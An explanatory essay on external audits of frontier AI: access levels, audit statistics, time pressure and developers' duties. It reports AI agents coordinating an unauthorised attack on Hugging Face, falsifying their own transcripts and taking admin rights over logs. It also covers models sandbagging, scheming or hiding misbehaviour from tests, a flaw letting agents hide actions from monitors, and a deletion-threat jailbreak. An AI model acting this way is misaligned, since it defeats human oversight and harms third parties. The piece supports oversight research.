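# When AI developers may delay or set conditions on outside audits of their systems

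## What is an external audit of a frontier AI system, and what does access to it consist of?

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of its developer's safety practices, by people who do not work for the developer. It can be a few days of tests on a chatbot before its release or months of work inside the company's offices. "Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose ones, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build them.

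An evaluator is the outside person or body that carries out an audit. Most audits begin with the developer's permission, because the developer runs the model on its own servers, keeps the records of how it built and tested the model, and employs the people who know what went wrong during that work. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found that most evaluators got only the access that any customer has. A few got more under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. In those cases, the developer had a large say in when the audit took place, what it covered and what was made public afterwards.

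### What there is to examine

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, correcting the weights after each error, and then train it further for particular skills. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the scoring can be flawed, a model can learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and outside evaluators look for it.

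Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who has several checkpoints can run the same test on each and see roughly when a behaviour first appeared, which nobody can tell from the finished model alone.

The developer adds safeguards to the model. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon. Others sit outside the model, including classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and systems that monitor what the model does. A company also runs many versions at once. Brundage and colleagues list internal research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can therefore be right about the flagship product but miss a riskier version.

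### Five kinds of audit

Audits differ by who asks for them and what that party wants to know. The developer usually requests testing before release, to learn what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5 for, among other things, how long it could work on its own, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how good it was at cyber-attacks. Sometimes outsiders review the developer's experiments instead of running the model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI had outsiders review its worst-case experiments over several weeks, reasoning that few groups outside the large developers had the equipment to repeat them.

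Governments also test AI systems. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how its parts fit together. CAISI then found an attack on the released version that took over a user's session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer for weeks or months and use some of its internal resources. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. One flaw they found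 could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger round with four outside groups, on terms that some safety researchers criticise.

The purpose of an investigation after an incident is to establish what happened and why. Outside investigators tend to start with the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by their access, and its typical outside investigator, a regulator or response team that arrives after the fact, has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. For anything deeper, the investigator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model, which is often the company under investigation.

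A compliance audit addresses the narrower question of whether the developer did what the rules require. That question comes from the law or from a regulator acting under it. Brundage and colleagues list several rules that auditors could check a company against, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. How far any of these rules obliges a company to give auditors access is a separate issue.

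Independent researchers can study a model through its public product without an invitation from the developer. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the team changed the identity it presented to the model and kept the tasks the same. The core of that design requires only prompts and answers. But researchers who must wait for the public product cannot warn anyone before its release, and the product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

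Real audits do not always fit a single category. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information, though no product launch had prompted the audit. METR assessed the companies themselves and plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

Five evaluators come up most often:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests models and their safeguards.
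- CAISI, its American counterpart, tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and products for security holes.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, AI research included.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce studies how models behave and builds tools with which others can do the same.

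Developers have given these bodies nearly all their access voluntarily. CAISI and UK AISI test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and no statute required OpenAI to open its offices to METR. A developer that promises voluntary access and then refuses it breaks, at worst, a contract or a public pledge. Where a law requires access, a developer needs a legal ground to refuse. The EU's code of practice falls between the two because companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories take on requirements, including giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

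### The five parts of access

Access is whatever the developer lets the evaluator use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the model, information about the model, and time. Recent agreements also depend on people and publication, which fall outside that scheme.

The most limited form of access to the model is black-box access, in which the evaluator types text and reads the reply, as a customer does. A developer can add to this considerably. It can supply checkpoints, switch off the classifiers, or provide a helpful-only version, which answers any request however harmful, so that refusals don't hide what the model is able to do. It can also show the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Evaluators read that text for signs of sandbagging, which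 is deliberate underperformance in a test.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The evaluator may fine-tune the model (train it a little further on data of the evaluator's choosing) or see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Log-probabilities save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only prompt the model and read its answers has about a 90% chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it.

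White-box access is full access to the model. The evaluator can inspect and change activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while handling a prompt, and can use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. The evaluator doesn't need to take the weights away to do this. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can work on site, or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers.

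(The vocabulary is not uniform. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, grey-box means having the logs and settings of a deployed system without any of the model's internals. The senses given by Charnock and colleagues are the ones that matter for audits before release.)

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can give auditors into four groups: the training data, the settings under which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. The developer can share more or less detail in each group. For test results, it may give only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones, or it may share full reports and transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that evaluators should get only the minimum information necessary and that training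 data and weights need protection.

Auditors need people to explain a company's documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. An engineer can point out that an auditor's list of questions is wrong, whereas an auditor reading files finds answers only to the questions already on it.

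**Time** covers both how many days the evaluator gets and when those days fall relative to the decision at stake. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators have often had less. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

**Publication.** An evaluator may be free to publish little of what it learns. Most agreements include publication review, which lets the developer read, redact or approve a report before it appears. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require its written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A partial remedy is the evaluator's right to disclose the conditions and limits under which it worked, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)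 treats that right as essential to its four-month, six-person assessment at OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a single agreement that includes all five parts. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought. It also gets selected alignment evaluations (tests for faults such as deception), a large number of transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, work on site with a point of contact at the company and have six weeks for the assessment. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant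 it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the first three parts into levels, so that evaluators, companies and officials can refer to all three at once. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the evaluator can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
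| AL1 | Black-box access with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and a switch for the classifiers; outline information on training data, settings and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Find obvious vulnerabilities and offer basic assurance | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model samples its answers, log-probabilities and classifier responses; a detailed account of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | Design tailored tests, repeat them for statistical reliability, put the safeguards under targeted stress | A significant jump in capabilities |
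| AL3 | Activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods and the classifiers themselves; a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Probe the upper limit of capabilities, search for hidden behaviour and sandbagging, check the developer's reported results against its records | A step change in capabilities, where the decision to deploy depends on the result |

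The paper matches the levels to three phrases in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. It presents this as its own interpretation and concedes that the code allows others. The matching is awkward for the industry because the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet even AL1, the lowest level, while the paper considers AL2 already clearly within developers' reach.

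In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire, one of the four groups in OpenAI's November round, may change that. It is to send researchers who will analyse model internals, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

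A high access level does not guarantee a trustworthy conclusion. Brundage and colleagues rate trustworthiness on a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and they judge the two highest not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they examine.

### Scope, condition, delay, objection and obstruction

Five more terms describe what happens when a developer does not grant access immediately and unconditionally. The examples for all five use a hypothetical developer that plans to release a model on 1 June and has promised an evaluator access from 1 May.

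*Scope* is the agreed list of questions, systems and periods that the audit covers. For example, the developer and the evaluator might agree to examine whether the release version can help with cyber-attacks, and leave biology out. There is nothing wrong with a narrow scope. But if the evaluator cannot get the logs it needs to answer the cyber question, that is a scope limitation, which its report should state.

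A *condition* is a term that the evaluator must accept before or during access, such as doing all work on company laptops in a company office. Some conditions make deeper access possible. Under managed access, agreed protective measures let an inspector check a claim without seeing every secret.

*Delay* means postponing access past the date promised, required, or needed for the decision that the audit should inform. If a developer promises access on 1 May and grants it on 20 May, access is 19 days late. Even if the developer had promised no date, access on 3 June would be late for a decision taken on 1 June.

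A *procedural objection* challenges how an audit is run (who does it, when, under what authority, and how widely), not its findings. For example, a developer might ask the evaluator to replace a team member who left a rival company in April.

*Obstruction* is unjustified delay, conditions or objections that keep evaluators from answering the audit's question. For example, a developer might delay access until 30 May, citing scheduling, while its own staff test the same model all month, and then release the model on 1 June. The dates alone would not show obstruction, because the same delay would have had a security reason if the evaluator had discovered an intruder in its computer systems on 30 April and needed four weeks to remove them.

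## How does late, short or partial access weaken what an audit can show?

If a developer promises an evaluator access on 1 May, grants it on 20 May and still releases the model on 1 June, the evaluator loses 19 of its 31 days. The effect depends on the audit, but for one common kind of test it is easy to calculate.

The test consists of runs in which the model attempts a task from start to finish and the evaluator checks whether the model misbehaved, such as by lying about its results. An evaluator with fewer days of access can usually complete fewer runs.

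### Fewer runs

Suppose the model lies about its results in 0.2% of runs, or once in 500 on average. That is easy to overlook, yet a model that carries out a million tasks a day would do it 2,000 times a day. Each run has a 0.998 chance of going well. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance that the evaluator sees at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^n

An evaluator with 1,500 runs has about a 95% chance of detecting this model's problem. With 300 runs, the chance is about 45%, so the evaluator is more likely than not to miss it.

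In practice the evaluator doesn't know the failure rate and has to work out how high it could still be after n runs with no failures. Statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound near 3/n. (The bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) The upper bound is therefore about 0.2% after 1,500 runs without a failure and 1% after 300. An evaluator who writes only "we found no failures" doesn't tell readers how high the rate could still be.

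### A narrow scope

Few runs are a smaller problem than a narrow scope. Say that before the audit there is a 30% chance that the developer's systems have a serious problem, and that the audit would catch such a problem 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a problem exists despite a clean result is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%

An audit with a 95% chance of catching a problem is very useful. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be in the public product, an internal research model, or a version built for a single customer, and the developer gives the evaluator access only to the public product. The chance of catching the problem falls to a third of 95%, or about 32%. If the evaluator began by estimating a 30% chance that a problem exists, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 23%.

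More testing of the public product barely helps. The table uses the same assumptions, for a problem that appears in 0.2% of runs in the place where it exists.

| What the evaluator tests | Total runs | Chance of catching a problem that exists | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place of three | 300 | 15% | 27% |
| One place of three | 1,500 | 32% | 23% |
| One place of three | 15,000 | 33% | 22% |
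| All three places, 500 runs each | 1,500 | 63% | 14% |
| All three places, 1,500 runs each | 4,500 | 95% | 2% |

Doing ten times as many runs in the same place lowers the remaining risk by less than half a percentage point, while spreading the original 1,500 runs over all three places lowers it by nine percentage points.

The assumption that the problem is equally likely to be in each place can be wrong in either direction. If the evaluator has good grounds to think that four fifths of the risk lies in the public product, a clean result there leaves only a 9% chance of a problem, and a narrow scope may be sensible. But the developer often knows more than the evaluator about where the problem is. If it gives access only to a place with a one-in-ten chance of holding the problem, a clean result lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 30% to 28%, so the audit was hardly worth doing.

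Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a company's overall risk from one part of the company. This can happen even when an audit covers every model. The developer may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, so customers use a different configuration from the one the evaluator tested. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public interface well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

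### When runs tell less than they seem to

The other assumption was that the runs are independent, and it fails easily. An evaluator might make its 1,500 runs by repeating 15 prompts 100 times each. If the failure occurs at random, the chance of catching it is still 95%. But if the model fails every time on 0.2% of prompts and never on the rest, only the number of different prompts matters, and the chance drops to about 3%. Writing varied and realistic tasks takes far longer than repeating old ones, which is one reason a short audit with many runs can still be weak.

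Some failures occur only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase or type of user. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk in real use when the expected number of test samples containing the trigger is small. For example, if one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the expected number in 1,500 runs is 0.15, so the evaluator will probably never encounter it.

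The calculations also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise safety tests and suppress misbehaviour during them. If there is an even chance that a model with the problem would do this, the chance of a problem after a clean result from the thorough audit of all three places rises from 2% to 18%, and more runs of the same kind would not lower it. To find out whether the model can tell a test from real use, the paper recommends training probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. This requires access to the model's internals.

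### Shallow access to the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers miss too much. With white-box access, evaluators can mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The researchers also called for "outside-the-box" access to the code, documentation, training data and deployment details. At the time, audits of the leading systems relied mainly on prompts and answers.

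In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor whose company does black-box work dismissed the paper's list of limitations as the product of academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position in between. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. It says this access gives auditors concrete evidence about the specific system and lets them test situations that have not yet occurred and use the same method whatever the model's design.

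Later experiments suggest that white-box access does not always help an audit. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often it identified a behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. The most successful tools were black-box ones that generated and organised prompts for the investigator. In one group of models, white-box tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. In another, they made almost no difference. In a third, no tool, white-box or black-box, raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it compared with plain conversation with the model.

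Prompting can also fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without access to the model's internals could not detect a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom the model served. Srivastava's mathematics may also explain why white-box results vary so much. The number of samples his method needs rises with the inverse square of the probe's quality, so a probe half as good needs four times as many samples. How much auditors gain from access to activations depends on the tools they use to read them, and those tools are still poor.

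An evaluator looking for hidden behaviour today therefore probably loses less if a developer withholds activations than if it withholds time, internal documents or a version of the model without refusals. Explaining a failure is a different task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a prompt that threatens to delete a model to get it to explain how to make a bomb. A black-box evaluator can report that the prompt works but can't say which part of the model failed or how to improve it.

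### Testing only the finished model

Most testing before release uses the final checkpoint or one close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this is not enough to detect scheming. According to the paper, a scheming model escapes detection only if it is both good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing alarming while watched, and obscure enough in its reasoning that evaluators cannot work out how it would act in other circumstances. A finished model may meet both conditions when an earlier checkpoint did not, because later training may have hidden a tendency that was obvious halfway through.

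Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training themselves, in three ways that differ in what the developer has to share:

- They could test intermediate checkpoints. The developer could even run the evaluators' tests for them and hand back the results, though evaluators learn more if they can follow up on what they find.
- They could inspect the training data, the training tasks and the model's attempts at them. A model that fakes good behaviour in an evaluator's test is worrying, but one that did so during its actual training is worse, because the training may have repeatedly rewarded it.
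- They could review the developer's decisions. Suppose staff notice sinister reasoning in the chain of thought and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. One such correction may be reasonable. After many, an evaluator who reads a harmless chain of thought in the final checkpoint can't tell whether the model has improved or has only learned to write differently.

The argument has gaps, most of which Apollo admits. It is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, although it considers this likely. Scheming might also emerge without leaving a trace at any stage, in which case neither approach would work. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments, which gives it an interest in the demand for them.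 Still, the proposal has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of scheming. Evaluators can examine a training run while it is still going on, whereas tests of the final checkpoint take place between the end of training and the release, when each extra day may delay the product.

### Findings that arrive too late

An audit before release is meant to inform the release decision, which it can do only if its findings arrive first. If a developer releases a model on 1 June and the evaluator discovers on 3 June that it helps with cyber-attacks, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the product. But it can't undo two days of use or, if it published the weights, recall the copies others have downloaded.

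Evaluators who wait for the public product have too little time and too shallow a view of the system. Charnock and colleagues note that per-customer usage limits can prevent evaluators from making enough runs for a statistically sound result, and that the product's safeguards also interfere with their tests.

Access can also come too early. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the version evaluators tested is no longer a good guide to the released one. Developers have a fair point, but it is a better reason to add a second, shorter round of tests on the release version than to withhold early access. Evaluators can use an early checkpoint to design and debug their tests, which takes most of the time, and then repeat the important ones on the release version.

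An audit finding that arrives in time can still become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues found that developers gave some outside evaluators no time before release, others less than a week, and others more than 20 business days. Prominent models with short testing periods include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which evaluators had for one week, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had for about as long.

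According to the paper, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts because they have no time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model show its full abilities, or repeat a test that went wrong. They may miss a dangerous capability, or overstate one because they could not rerun the test that seemed to reveal it. A longer audit requires the developer's staff to support the evaluators for longer and may delay the release.

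In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked developers for the longest continuous period any outside evaluator had with a model before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered more than three weeks but declined to name its evaluators. OpenAI answered more than two weeks for its o3 model. The next option up was "more than three weeks", so the evaluator with the longest access had roughly 10 to 15 business days, fewer than the EU code's 20. Elon Musk's xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release. These answers are self-reported and describe the best case at each company.

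Query caps, like short access periods, limit how many runs an audit can include. With a cap, a three-week audit can have only the statistical power of one lasting a few days. OpenAI told the institute that its evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers but still had a cap, whereas Zhipu said it set none.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows in unusual detail what investigators miss when time and records are short. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on cyber-security tests, exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. (The incident is also a warning about the arithmetic above, since runs that communicate with each other are not independent.)

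METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee carry out at its offices. The plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the agents' use of similar boards during training since May, their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether the company's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms in outline. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's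 models.

The investigators began their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, with about 80 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. They asked for more and received about 200, but the full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first report that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a much broader set of records, and offered to go ahead without them if the report stated the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them, saying that assembling them would take substantial additional time, and invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August to work on what they had.

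During that second visit, the investigators tested how complete the records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their collection. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, so even a careful reading of them would miss most of what the agents did. The transcripts were also not a random sample, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

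OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The combined set of about 1,300 covered over 90% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned from it that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of the records. They also found that a recurring term on the board, which they had taken for a project phase, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. A report published after the two planned days would have contained neither finding.

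Six days were still far too few to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team handed most of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported in November. The model that did the analysis was also one of the two that took part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Nobody had time to read the results of some searches.

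More time on site would not have solved every problem. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the record but could not rule it out. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

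OpenAI extended the visit twice, made nine researchers available and published no redacted version that METR considered misleading on an important point without a note saying so. Short investigations can also be useful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. But METR knew how incomplete its early reports were only because it could check them against the message board. An evaluator without a comparable record may not be able to tell that it has seen only 30% of the evidence.

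### Tying confidence to access

Brundage and colleagues would make such differences visible by assigning every audit one of their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; black-box access to several versions, some non-public information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
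| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
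| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

Auditors word their conclusions differently at each level. At AAL-1, they might say that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack. At AAL-2, they might say that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The first statement depends heavily on what the company told the auditors, and the second mostly on what they saw for themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1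 million or more.

The scale draws on auditing in other industries, and real cases fit it imperfectly. METR's six days at OpenAI were shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, yet the investigators read unredacted records of an incident, access that the scale classes as AAL-2. The scale is useful mainly because it requires auditors to state what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to list anything the auditors left out and why, including any denial of access.

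One proposal is that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The strength of that inference should depend on how much more often developers with a serious problem refuse than those without one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, and that 60% of developers with such a problem would refuse a certain request, against 40% of those without one. A refusal then raises the chance of a problem to 39%. If developers without a problem refuse just as often, because the request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, the refusal is not evidence of a problem, though the auditor still lacks whatever the request would have provided.

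## What do developers owe outside evaluators, and what may they protect?

Refusing access looks worse if the developer owed it to someone and had no good reason to withhold it. Most access is voluntary, so a developer that turns evaluators away has usually broken no law, and anyone who thinks it still acted wrongly needs a moral argument.

### Why a developer might owe access

One argument starts from Brundage and colleagues' observation that people outside the company bear the risks of frontier AI and have little ability to examine or contest them. Unlike customers, who can stop using a product, these people can't opt out of a test they don't know about. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in the cyber-security tests from which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

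Developers owe outside evaluators some access because people outside an AI company can't tell whether it is being careful. Pedestrians have the same difficulty with drivers, who put them at risk without asking. That is why drivers have to pass a test, and why in many countries someone other than the owner checks the brakes. Critics may object that pedestrians don't get to inspect the brakes themselves, so a developer, like a driver, owes the public only care, and legislatures should decide which risks need inspection. But legislatures have only begun to set up comparable checks for AI. A company whose models can do little harm owes little access, and even the largest developer owes it to someone competent, not to everyone who asks.

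Another argument is that nobody should judge their own case. A developer that tests its own model, interprets the results and decides on the release has a financial interest in the outcome, which can affect how it treats inconvenient findings. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how other industries organise audits, Google dismissed researchers who had criticised large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

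Developers can object that their staff know the system far better than any outside evaluator, and that an evaluator the company picks and pays also has a conflict of interest. The first objection is a reason to involve staff, which no serious proposal for audits rules out. The second is harder to dismiss. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. They also cite evidence that car owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one. But the second objection does not justify self-assessment. If it holds, outside evaluators still need access, and someone other than the developer should also choose or pay them.

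A company can also bind itself by a promise. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pledged to give evaluators employee-like access. Sceptics may reply that a public pledge is not a contract, that the evaluators gave nothing in return, and that plans change. They may also argue that executives will make fewer ambitious statements if critics treat every one as binding.

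But a promise can create an obligation, even without payment, if other people rely on it. Legislators may postpone a law because of a pledge, employees may stay at the company, and evaluators may turn down other work. If circumstances change, the company can say so and explain what it will do instead. It can't fairly keep the trust it gained while quietly delivering less. The weakness of this argument is that the duty depends on what the company promised. A vague pledge creates a vague duty, and a developer that promised nothing has no duty of this kind.

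The last argument is that when a developer tells customers and governments that its system is safe enough to use, it is asking for their trust and should let someone check. Publishing the evidence may not be enough because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An evaluator bound to confidentiality can check claims that the company couldn't substantiate in public. One objection is that this duty gives companies a reason to say less, since a company that publishes detailed safety claims would owe more access than one that publishes nothing. That is true of this argument alone, but the silent company still owes access because it puts other people at risk. The argument from risk is the most important of the four because it applies whether or not a developer makes safety claims.

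On all four arguments, developers owe access mainly to the public, with evaluators as the means of providing it. They owe evaluators themselves less, beginning with freedom from retaliation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Raji and colleagues describe how New York University researchers who studied Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that developers could suspend safety researchers' accounts when enforcing their terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

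*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer grant any further request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse and, if it refuses, tell the evaluator why.

### Trade secrets

Developers spend enormous sums on training methods and research, and a rival that learned the results could save much of that expense. Giving evaluators access to source code, training data and internal research documents increases the risk of such a leak, but access to the model's answers adds little risk because customers already see them. Evaluators who work on site may also come across secrets unrelated to their audit.

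American courts have faced a similar problem with software that produces evidence against criminal defendants. Some developers refused to show defence lawyers how their software worked, even under a protective order, which limits who may see the information and how they may use it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that there should be no trade secret privilege in criminal cases and that protective orders are enough. Criminal defendants are unlikely to compete with the developer. Pamela Samuelson's review in Jotwell (2017) explains that the case for the privilege is much stronger in civil suits, where the two sides are often competitors.

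A California appeals court had taken the opposite view in 2015. Martell Chubbs wanted the source code of TrueAllele, the program that had produced forensic evidence against him. The court held that he first had to make a specific showing that the code was relevant and necessary. According to Midpage's *People v. Chubbs*, the developer argued that disclosure would harm it competitively and that nobody needed the code to judge the program's reliability. The second claim has some merit, because an expert can learn a lot by running a program on samples with known answers. But a defendant who has never seen the code will struggle to explain which part he needs.

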